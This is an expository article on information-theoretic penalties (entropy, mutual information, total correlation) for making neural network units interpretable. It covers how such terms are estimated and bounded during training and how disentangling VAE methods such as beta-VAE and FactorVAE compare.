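# Information-theoretic regularisation for interpretable neural networks

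## What an information penalty is and why it might make units readable

Information-theoretic regularisation is a family of methods for training artificial neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each with many small computing elements. Training adjusts the connections between these elements to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a task. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that makes training favour some solutions over others that fit the data about as well. An information penalty is a regulariser built from entropy, mutual information or code length, which are quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Some researchers use such penalties in the hope of making a network readable, meaning that a person can look at one part of it and say what that part responds to.

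A unit is one scalar or one feature map inside a network. It may be a neuron, a latent variable in a model that generates data, an output that the designers have tied to a named concept, or a convolutional filter, which slides over an image and maps where its pattern occurs. Reading a network unit by unit is an example of what *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls decomposability, which means understanding a model through its components, as engineers understand a machine through its modules.

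Reading one unit at a time works best with monosemantic units, which respond to one recognisable feature. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found a unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, and another that responds to horses and dogs. They describe both as generalisations of a concept, which is easier to accept for the horses and dogs than for the ellipsoids and jets. An aircraft's body is roughly a white ellipsoid, but someone who sees the unit fire still cannot tell whether the picture contains an aircraft without consulting other units.

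*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls a method passive if it explains a network after training and active if it changes the architecture or the training itself. It reports that active methods most often add a regularisation term. Passive methods cannot harm performance because they leave the network unchanged. However, Fan and colleagues point out that a passive explanation never matches the model exactly, since an exact match would be the model itself, and that users often do not know where the two differ. An information penalty is an active method that aims to make the network's own units readable, but training must then optimise the penalty and the task together.

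An experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on whether readability and accuracy must compete. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A following layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated layer supports the same classifications, but the number of distinct visual concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Networks with the same task loss can therefore differ in how readable their units are, and a penalty could in principle select among equally accurate networks. The experiment does not show whether training with a penalty would find a more readable network without losing accuracy.

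### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

The entropy of a unit $Z$ is its average uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

A binary unit that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, one that is on a tenth of the time has 0.47 bits, and one that never changes has 0. The same formula, summed over combinations of values, gives the joint entropy $H(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ of several units. Entropy is also the lower limit on average code length, since an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$. Penalties on code length are therefore related to penalties on entropy.

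Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after learning $Y$. *Perceptual Neural Organization* (Linsker, 1990) informally describes mutual information as high when two signals tend to occur together and zero when knowing one signal does not change what to expect of the other.

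Total correlation extends this to any number of units. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$TC(Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = \sum_{i} H(Z_i) - H(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

It is zero exactly when the units are independent, and for two units it equals their mutual information. Take two binary units, each on half the time:

| How the two units behave | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
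|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Agree nine times in ten | 2 bits | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always copy each other | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The independent pair has four equally likely states and the copying pair only two, so one bit of the copying pair's activity is redundant. With three or more units, checking pairs can miss redundancy. If the independent pair is joined by a third unit that is on exactly when the other two differ, every pair is still independent, but any two units determine the third, and the total correlation is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit.

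The general loss has the form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

where $R$ is the information term and the weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much it counts. With $R = TC$ training punishes dependence between units. With $R = -I(Z;C)$, where $C$ is the class of the input, it rewards a unit for carrying information about the class. At $\lambda = 0$ the training is ordinary. A large $\lambda$ has its own danger, easy to see in the case of total correlation: units that never change are independent of everything, so a dead layer has a perfect score. Something else in the objective, usually the task loss, has to keep information in the units. The formulas also assume known probabilities, whereas a real network has continuous activations and a finite sample of data, so in practice training works with estimates or bounds.

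### Two hypotheses about readable units

These formulas don't include a human reader, so linking bits to readability requires a hypothesis. Proposals in this field rely mainly on two.

The independence hypothesis is that a person can understand independent units one at a time, because the probability of any pattern across them is the product of their separate probabilities. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) notes that the probability of any logical function of such units can therefore be calculated from their individual probabilities alone. For twenty binary units, that means 20 numbers instead of the 1,048,575 that an arbitrary joint distribution requires. However, these numbers describe only how often the units fire. They don't show what the units represent or how later layers combine them, and a network's decision can depend on an interaction between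 two units even when they are independent.

The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961) that sensory relays recode their messages to reduce redundancy, the unused fraction of a channel's capacity, while losing comparatively little information. A later formal version, described in *Generalized Independent Components Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2018), seeks an invertible code that minimises the sum of the units' separate entropies. Because an invertible code leaves the joint entropy unchanged, minimising this sum is the same as minimising total correlation. The invertibility requirement also rules out the dead layer as a solution. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, which seeks such codes with neural networks, already links them to meaning. Its principle encourages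 each unit to extract "abstract concepts" that are statistically independent of those on which the other units focus.

Barlow's own example shows how much this link depends on assumptions. Two input fibres, A and B, seldom fire, and B hardly ever fires without A. A relay with two output fibres has to pass on every combination with as few impulses as possible. It assigns silence to the most common input (neither fires) and an impulse on both output fibres to the rarest (B alone). One output fibre then fires exactly when A and B differ, and Barlow remarks that nobody could describe it adequately from its responses to either input alone. With invented frequencies of 85% neither, 9% both, 5% A alone and 1% B alone, the total correlation is 0.26 bits between the inputs and about 0.002 bits between the outputs. The code removes nearly all the dependence and loses no information, but one unit now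 signals "A and B differ" instead of "A". That may or may not be more useful to know, but the drop in total correlation does not establish which is easier to read. The same difficulty arises more generally with latent codes.

Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) withdrew part of the proposal. He still held that redundancy matters, because it carries knowledge about the environment, but he thought he had overemphasised compression. A compressed code typically spreads each input over many active neurons, and in general no element is active only for one input of interest. In a simple model, telling $R$ input states apart takes about $\log_2 R$ elements, but reliably counting how often each occurs takes about $R$. For a thousand states, that is about ten elements versus a thousand. Barlow was writing about brains and learning, not about inspecting networks, but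 an element that is active for only one thing is very nearly what an interpreter wants, and by this estimate a code made of such elements needs many more of them than a compressed code does.

The other idea, the short-description hypothesis, is that a unit needs only a short description if it is informative about one identifiable thing and little else. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit that is on for a single class carries 0.47 bits about the class label, while a unit that is on for an arbitrary five carries a full bit, the most a binary unit can. The five-class unit is much harder to describe, because the description has to list all five classes. If the target is instead whether the input belongs to one particular class, the order reverses. The unit for that class still carries 0.47 bits, but a five-class unit that includes it carries only 0.11. Whether rewarding information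 makes units more readable therefore depends on what they are rewarded for being informative about.

Information penalties are usually traced to Ralph Linsker's principle of maximum information preservation, or infomax. In *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (1987), Linsker proposed that the connections from one layer to the next should develop so that the outputs convey as much information as possible about the inputs, given processing noise and limits on the cells. *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* (1988) describes this quantity as the information that the cells' outputs convey jointly, which makes it a weak guide to single units. *Deriving Receptive Fields Using An Optimal Encoding Criterion* (1992) shows this for a linear network with a one-dimensional "retina" of 64 nodes. A filter confined to a small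 patch and a filter spread over the entire retina can be equally optimal, although only the first is easy to describe. When Linsker added a slight nonlinearity, which strengthened large responses relative to noise, infomax favoured the local filter for inputs made of local bumps, and in general tended to concentrate activity in a few nodes. This added constraint, rather than infomax alone, improved the units. Later proposals apply Linsker's quantity to single units, rewarding them for information about a chosen target.

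Redundancy reduction and infomax are closely related but distinct goals. Linsker notes that Atick and Redlich, who started from redundancy reduction with a limit on information loss, arrived at the same optimal filter gain as his except for the choice of constraint. *A note on the expected minimum error probability in equientropic channels* (2016) points out that independence maximises joint entropy only if the separate entropies are fixed. In the table above, two fair units that agree nine times in ten have a joint entropy of 1.47 bits, while two independent units that are each on a tenth of the time have 0.94 bits. Rewarding joint entropy therefore favours the first pair, whereas penalising dependence favours the second.

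### How researchers measure readability

Testing either hypothesis requires a measure of readability separate from the penalty. If a network is trained to reduce total correlation, a lower total correlation afterwards shows only that the optimiser worked. Studies repeatedly use five kinds of readability measure.

- **Overlap with labelled image regions.** Bau and colleagues mark where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, then divide the area that these regions share with a concept's labelled regions by the area that the two cover together. A unit counts as a detector if the ratio exceeds 0.04 for one of 1,197 concepts.
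- **Disentanglement scores.** A latent code is the vector of units from which a generative model reconstructs or produces data, and a factor is a property that varies in the data and that a person can name, such as size or position. The scores estimate how far each unit tracks one factor, so they require data with known factors.
- **Leakage scores.** These apply to units that bear the name of a concept. They estimate how much information such a unit carries beyond the concept, for instance extra hints about the final answer.
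- **Automated explanation scores.** A language model writes a description of a unit from examples that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict the unit's activity on other examples. The score is the match between prediction and fact.
- **Tests with people.** Participants name what a unit responds to, judge a proposed label or predict the unit's behaviour.

Overlap, disentanglement, leakage and automated explanation scores are proxies for a human reader, and they can rise without any gain in human understanding. For example, the overlap threshold of 0.04 is low, although Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stays stable at other thresholds. A unit that passes the threshold for several concepts keeps only its top-ranked label, which hides some of the mixing. A unit that tracks something clear but absent from the labelled data looks unreadable.

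The same team checked its automatic labels against human judgement. Raters saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covered only units for which raters had accepted an earlier human-written label, 194 of 256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In that layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the labelled colours and textures described only a minority of those units well. A change in overlap score is therefore better evidence about late layers than about early ones.

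## How the information terms are computed during training

Training with an information term requires the term's gradient as well as an estimate of its value. In an ordinary network, even the true value of the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is useless for training.

### Why the true value is useless

An ordinary network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose that one unit's activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we sort its values into 2 equal bins, it carries 1 bit of information about the input. With 30 bins it carries 4.9 bits, and with $2^{32}$ bins it carries 32. The network sets no minimum bin size, so the information has no limit. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the information is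 infinite for almost every choice of weights if the inputs vary continuously and the units use a tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU activation function (the curve that turns a unit's weighted input into its output).

On a finite dataset, the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations is finite, but gradient descent cannot optimise it. If 4,096 equally likely inputs all produce different activations, the activations identify each input exactly, and the mutual information is $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits whatever the weights are. It changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing exactly the same activations. Amjad and Geiger point out that its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

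*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal bins, computed the information between the input and each hidden layer from the binned values, and plotted it rising and then falling during training. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues used a model with a single tanh unit to trace the fall to the bins. As the unit's weight grows, its activations pile up near −1 and 1, so most of them land in the two outermost bins and the binned information drops to about 1 bit. When Saxe and colleagues instead spaced the bins evenly in the unit's weighted input, the information kept rising.

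In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) repeated the original calculation with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened towards the constant 12 bits. They concluded that the binned value measures how tightly inputs of the same class cluster in activation space. Clustering may be worth encouraging, but it is a geometric property, and the measured amount depends on the bin size.

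Information about the class label doesn't have this problem. As *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) notes, it is always finite, since a label with ten equally common classes contains only 3.3 bits. Networks with coarsely rounded activations are another exception. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes the exact information in such networks, although the value still changes in steps.

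Noise inside the network makes the information finite and lets it change smoothly with the weights, because two activations that lie closer together than the scale of the noise become hard to distinguish. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit of a four-layer network that classified handwritten digits. The network made an average of 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5, so the lowest noise level barely affected accuracy. Estimating the information still took many samples. For one of their plots, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion, although 4 million gave stable results in practice. The number needed also grows exponentially with the number of units. Repeating this estimate at every training step is infeasible, so penalties use substitutes that require less computation.

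### Noise and a fixed prior

One substitute keeps the noise and simplifies the formula. For each input $x$, the network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each unit, and the activation $Z$ is a random draw from that Gaussian. The calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right]$$

which is the average number of extra bits that it takes to encode draws from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is never negative. Mutual information is the average divergence between a unit's distribution for one input and its distribution over all inputs, an identity that also underlies the neural estimators in Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*:

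$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,D\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The difficult part is $p(z)$, which mixes the distributions for every possible input. The substitute replaces it with a fixed distribution $r(z)$, the prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. To see the effect, split the logarithm:

$$\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{r(z)} = \log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)} + \log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}$$

Averaged over inputs and noise, the first term on the right is $I(X;Z)$ and the second is $D(p(z)\|r(z))$. Therefore

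$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,D\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = I(X;Z) + D\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \;\ge\; I(X;Z)$$

The penalty is an upper bound on the true information, and exceeds it by the KL divergence of the real distribution of activations from the prior. If the noise in a layer is independent across units and the prior also treats units as independent, the penalty is a sum over units, and the KL divergence includes the units' total correlation.

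For one Gaussian unit and the standard prior, the divergence for a single input is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\right)$$

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) = 0.818$ nats, or 1.18 bits. Now suppose there are only two inputs, equally common, one with mean 1 and the other with mean −1. The unit can carry at most 1 bit about which of them occurred.

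| Noise $\sigma$ | Penalty (upper bound) | True information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.18 bits | 0.91 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.33 bits | 1.00 bits |

Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the penalty by 2.15 bits but the information by only 0.09 bits. The penalty therefore discourages precision even where it adds little information. The penalty is lowest when the unit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input. At that point the unit carries no information about the input, so the task loss has to keep the unit away from it.

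Amjad and Geiger argue that when training with objectives of this kind succeeds, the noise and the formulas used in place of mutual information contribute more than mutual information itself. They reason that any reversible transformation of a noiseless layer leaves its information about the input unchanged. The random rotation in Bau and colleagues' experiment is reversible, so it would leave this information unchanged even though it removed 80% of the matched concepts. Adding equal Gaussian noise to every unit would not distinguish the original layer from the rotated one, because rotating that noise does not change its distribution. To favour the more readable original, a penalty needs terms for individual units or noise that differs between them.

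### Discriminators and neural lower bounds

A discriminator is a second network that learns to distinguish genuine combinations of values from shuffled ones. To measure the dependence between two units, the genuine samples are the pairs of activations that occur on the same input. Shuffling one unit's values across the batch keeps its frequencies but breaks its link to the other unit. For total correlation, the procedure shuffles every unit separately. If $D$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to "genuine", and the two kinds of sample are equally common, the best possible discriminator satisfies

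$$\frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{p(z_1,z_2)}{p(z_1)\,p(z_2)}$$

The average logarithm of this ratio over genuine samples is the mutual information.

For the two binary units that agree nine times in ten, each agreeing combination has probability 0.45 among genuine pairs and 0.25 among shuffled ones, a ratio of 1.8. For disagreeing combinations the ratio is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. These ratios give an estimate of $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.53$ bits, which is correct. But a discriminator whose output is slightly too high on agreeing pairs, with $D = 0.7$ instead of 0.64, gives 0.87 bits, and one that always outputs 0.5 gives 0. The estimate from an imperfect discriminator is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

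Neural lower bounds correct for overconfidence. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which the estimator MINE uses, takes any function $T$ of the two variables, called a critic, and guarantees

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T}\right]$$

With the overconfident ratios as the critic, the second term subtracts 0.34 bits and the result is 0.527 bits, just under the true 0.531. Training the critic to maximise the right-hand side tightens the bound. However, Abdelaleem and colleagues note that MINE's estimates vary a great deal and are no longer strict lower bounds once a sample average replaces the exact one inside the logarithm. SMILE, a variant, limits the critic's values to reduce this variation. InfoNCE scores how well a critic picks out the true partner of each example from a batch of candidates. This makes it more stable but caps the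 estimate at the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

When the target is a class label $C$, a simpler lower bound comes from training a small classifier to predict the label from the unit. The bound is $H(C)$ minus the classifier's cross-entropy. It holds because an inaccurate model can only increase the cross-entropy, a fact that McAllester and Stratos (2018) use in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* to bound entropy from above. The label frequencies, and therefore $H(C)$, are usually known, so only the cross-entropy needs to be estimated.

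### Covariance and kernel measures

Covariance methods need no second network. They take the activations in a batch, compute the matrix $R$ of correlations between units, and treat the units as jointly Gaussian. In that case the total correlation is

$$TC = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det R$$

which for two units with correlation $\rho$ reduces to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. The formula is exact for Gaussian units, but otherwise it can err in either direction. The binary pair that agrees nine times in ten has a correlation of 0.8, for which the formula gives 0.74 bits instead of 0.53. For the three units in which the third is on exactly when the other two differ, all correlations are zero, so it gives 0 instead of 1 bit. It also needs many more examples than units, because with fewer examples than units the determinant is zero and the estimate infinite.

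Abdelaleem and colleagues found both kinds of error in continuous data. A Gaussian estimator matched the true information but failed once they cubed one of the variables. When they used a nonlinear network to turn ten underlying variables into 500-dimensional data, the Gaussian estimate grew without limit as they allowed it more correlated directions.

Kernel methods start from the similarities between examples. The kernel density estimator that Saxe and colleagues used takes the activation $h_i$ for each of $n$ inputs, places Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ around it, and computes

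$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is an upper bound on the information between the inputs and the noisy activations, and replacing $2\sigma^2$ with $8\sigma^2$ turns it into a lower bound. For the two-input unit with $\sigma = 0.5$, the bounds are 1.00 and 0.82 bits, closer to the true 0.91 than the fixed prior's 1.18. However, both bounds are computed as if the $n$ inputs were the entire distribution. On a batch of 128, neither can exceed 7 bits, so the upper bound does not hold for the full population of inputs. In Saxe and colleagues' analysis, the network did not contain the noise, so $\sigma$ was as arbitrary as a bin width.

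The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion gives up on bits altogether. It computes the similarity of every pair of examples according to one variable, does the same for the other, and measures whether the two sets of similarities vary together:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

Here $K$ and $L$ hold the two sets of similarities and $H$ subtracts their averages. With Gaussian similarities and unlimited data, the measure is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It takes little compute and has a smooth gradient, but its value depends on the width of the similarity function, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

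### Bounds on the wrong side

Lowering an upper bound is safe because the true information cannot exceed it, and raising a lower bound is safe because the true information cannot fall below it. Raising an upper bound or lowering a lower bound gives no such guarantee.

A penalty meant to reduce dependence between units may minimise a neural lower bound on their mutual information. The bound can fall because the units have become more independent or because the critic has become worse at detecting their dependence. A critic that outputs a constant gives 0 bits for the pair whose true dependence is 0.53 bits. The usual precaution is to keep retraining the critic as the main network changes, which makes training adversarial, but dependence can still remain if the critic is weak or learns too slowly. A low final bound is therefore poor evidence of independence unless a stronger, freshly trained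 critic also gives a low value.

Maximising an upper bound on information can fail to increase the information itself. A unit with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 for every input carries no information, yet its divergence from the standard normal prior is 50 nats, or 72 bits. Training to increase this divergence could simply move the mean further from zero.

An objective that rewards one kind of information and limits another, as the information bottleneck does, needs a lower bound on the first and an upper bound on the second. Covariance estimates, HSIC and raw discriminator ratios guarantee neither bound. They may still work as penalties, but a separate measurement is needed to establish how the information changed.

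### How much information a finite sample can reveal

McAllester and Stratos proved a limit that applies however good the critic is. If a method is guaranteed, for every possible distribution, to produce a value below the true mutual information with 99% confidence, then with $N$ samples that value will almost never exceed $2\ln N + 5$ nats. For 60,000 examples the limit is about 39 bits, and guaranteeing 200 bits would take around $10^{29}$ examples.

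Rare events limit how much information a method can safely report from a finite sample. Let $p$ be the distribution of genuine pairs and $q$ that of shuffled pairs, and suppose that $p$ differs enormously from $q$. Change $q$ slightly, so that on average one draw in $N$ comes from $p$ instead. A sample of $N$ draws has at least a one-in-four chance of containing none of these, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the original $q$. But after the change, the divergence between $p$ and $q$ is at most $\ln N$, so a method that must be right in both cases cannot safely report more than $\ln N$. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that, in practice, a trustworthy lower bound needs a sample size exponential in the information.

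The fixed-prior penalty avoids this limit because it is an upper bound. McAllester and Stratos also proposed subtracting one upper-bound entropy estimate from another. The difference can be large with ordinary samples, but it is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

The limit matters little for a penalty on a unit's information about ten classes, which is at most 3.3 bits and easily estimated from an ordinary dataset. It matters much more for a penalty on a whole layer's information about an image, which may be hundreds of bits. At that size, only an upper bound or an estimate without guarantees is available.

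Recent estimators have extended the practical range, but they have different weaknesses. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared three families on data with known information and found "no universal winner". Estimators based on distances between nearest neighbours beat critics in low dimensions but took too much computation on raw images. Critics worked with as few as 500 samples when the information was low, but failed when it was high. Estimators built on diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise step by step, scaled best to high information and many dimensions, but tended to overestimate with few samples. *MMG* (2025) found that one of these methods, MINDE, underestimated true values of 10 to 15 because its networks smoothed over sharp details in the distribution. Since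 diffusion estimates can err in either direction, they are not bounds, and using one as a penalty would mean keeping an entire generative model up to date as the units change.

Mutual information can sometimes be estimated even between high-dimensional variables. Abdelaleem and colleagues recovered 4 bits of information between two 500-dimensional variables from only 256 samples when ten hidden variables accounted for all the dependence. When the dependence was spread over 500 hidden variables, about 100,000 samples were not enough. Using 16,384 pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only their class, they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3.

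They also check whether an estimate is reliable by splitting the data into smaller and smaller subsets to see how the value changes. If it follows a straight line, they extrapolate to unlimited data. Otherwise, they report a failure. Their datasets are fixed, but a layer's activations change at every training step, so for an information penalty this check is most practical after training, on a frozen copy of the network.

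## Penalising dependence between the units of a latent code

The independence hypothesis applies most directly to latent codes. If the factors behind a set of images, such as the size and position of a shape, vary independently, then a code with one unit per factor has independent units. Penalising dependence might therefore lead training to that code without labels for the factors.

### Predictability minimisation

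An early method of this kind comes from *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992. Each unit has its own predictor, a small network that receives the outputs of all the other units and estimates the output of that one. If $y_i$ is the output of unit $i$, between 0 and 1, and $P_i$ is the prediction, the objective is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{inputs}}\sum_i (P_i - y_i)^2$$

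Training adjusts the predictors to lower $V$ and the units to raise it.

A perfect predictor outputs the average value of its unit given the values of the others. If the others carry no information about the unit, this prediction is constant and the average squared error reaches its maximum, the unit's variance. That variance is highest when the unit is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half. Raising $V$ therefore favours units that are binary, balanced and hard to predict from one another. A unit that never changes adds nothing to $V$, so a layer of constant units gets the worst possible score instead of a perfect one. Unneeded units can still become constant, because an extra active unit would make the others predictable. With four units and only four equally common inputs, five of ten runs ended with two constant units and two that together identified the input.

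Schmidhuber conjectured that a code of independent binary units maximises $V$ whenever such a code exists, but he proved this only for special cases. The margin over a dependent code can be small. For four inputs with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, an independent code gives $V = 2$, and a dependent code that also identifies every input gives 1.9. Seven of ten runs found an independent code, while the other three lost information about the input. With 16 equally common inputs and four units, one run in ten succeeded in one set-up and nine in ten in another, where success meant that the code was independent and preserved the input. These were toy problems, and Schmidhuber did not check whether a person could name what each unit represented.

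### What a variational autoencoder penalises

Later methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses an input $x$ into noisy Gaussian activations of the kind described in the previous section, and its decoder network reconstructs $x$ from them. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the fixed-prior penalty, with a standard normal prior $r(z)$.

This penalty equals $I(X;Z) + D(p(z)\,\|\,r(z))$. Because the prior treats the units as independent, the divergence from it splits further:

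$$\log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)} = \log\frac{p(z)}{\prod_j p(z_j)} + \sum_j \log\frac{p(z_j)}{r(z_j)}$$

The average of the first logarithm on the right is the total correlation, so the whole penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = I(X;Z) + TC(Z) + \sum_j D\big(p(z_j)\,\|\,r(z_j)\big)$$

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) derived this split in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. The last sum measures how far each unit's distribution over the entire dataset departs from the standard normal.

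In the two-input example from the previous section, suppose that two units both signal which of two equally common inputs occurred, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5. Their penalty is 2.36 bits, made up of 0.990 bits of information about the input, 0.835 bits of total correlation and 0.535 bits of remainder. Replacing one unit with pure noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 removes the duplication and reduces the total correlation to zero, but the code still carries 0.91 bits about the input, only 0.08 bits less than before.

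The three best-known methods differ in the weights that they give to these parts:

| Method | Information about the input | Total correlation | Per-unit remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the entire penalty by a number β greater than 1. A larger β pushes the units towards independence, but it also removes information about the input, which makes reconstructions worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced this drawback to the information part of the penalty. If β is too large, the code no longer contains enough information to recover the factors, so disentanglement peaks at some intermediate value of β.

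One response keeps the β-VAE penalty but relaxes it over time. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) gradually raised how much information the code may carry. They reasoned that a code with very little capacity will represent the factor that most reduces reconstruction error, then add other factors one at a time as its capacity grows. They reported robust disentanglement without the earlier loss of reconstruction accuracy. However, *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-made schedule is hard to control across datasets and can harm disentanglement. The paper instead uses a diffusion model to increase the capacity automatically.

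Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE instead add weight only to the total correlation. Their objectives are the same when β equals 1 + γ, but the two methods estimate the total correlation differently.

### Two estimates of total correlation

The density $p(z)$ is an average of one Gaussian per training image. Kim and Mnih first approximated it using only the images in a single batch. Even with 10,000 images, the estimated total correlation was negative, though the true value cannot be. As training proceeds, the encoder's Gaussians become narrow and hardly overlap, so a code drawn for one image lies far in the tails of the Gaussians for all the others. The estimated density is therefore close to zero unless the batch contains the image that produced the code.

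They therefore trained a discriminator to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. It consistently underestimated the total correlation, but its gradients were still good enough to reduce dependence, since the true total correlation fell during training and fell further when γ was larger.

Chen and colleagues avoided the second network by always including the image that produced the code. For a batch of $M$ images from a dataset of $N$, they used

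$$\log p(z_i) \approx \log \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(z_i\mid x_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the code drawn for image $x_i$. A similar formula for each unit gives the separate distributions. The estimate of the log-density is too low on average. Because total correlation subtracts the per-unit terms from the joint term, the errors partly offset each other, and the result is not a bound in either direction.

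### Reported gains in disentanglement

Kim and Mnih tested β-VAE and FactorVAE on two synthetic datasets with known factors. 2D Shapes has 737,280 black-and-white images, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. 3D Shapes has 480,000 colour images of objects in a room, with six factors.

To compute their disentanglement score, they hold one factor fixed, let the others vary, and find the unit that varies least. The score is the accuracy of predicting the fixed factor from which unit that is. With five factors, random guessing gives 0.2. They designed this score because the one from the β-VAE paper can be perfect even when a code misses a factor. A β-VAE that represented horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored orientation scored 100% on the older measure, because that measure's classifier could identify orientation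 as the fixed factor by elimination. Across their models, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.40.

| | β-VAE | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2D Shapes, best average score | about 0.73 | about 0.82 |
| 2D Shapes, reconstruction error at that score | about 45 | about 45 |
| 2D Shapes, log-likelihood of the best-scoring model | −46.1 | −51.9 |
| 3D Shapes, reconstruction error at the best average score | 3570 | 3515 |
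| 3D Shapes, log-likelihood of the best-scoring model | −3534 | −3520 |

On 2D Shapes, FactorVAE scored 0.09 higher than β-VAE with about the same reconstruction error. On 3D Shapes, their best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was 1.5% lower. Log-likelihood, which measures how well the whole model fits the data, was higher for β-VAE on 2D Shapes and for FactorVAE on 3D Shapes. An ordinary VAE had a higher log-likelihood than either (−43.3 on 2D Shapes and −3517 on 3D Shapes), so the penalty worsened the overall fit somewhat even where reconstruction barely changed.

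Both methods found position and size on 2D Shapes but had trouble separating orientation from shape. Kim and Mnih attribute part of this to using continuous Gaussian units for shape, which has only three discrete values. A version of FactorVAE that penalised the distance between the distribution of codes and the prior scored somewhat lower than the version that penalised total correlation alone.

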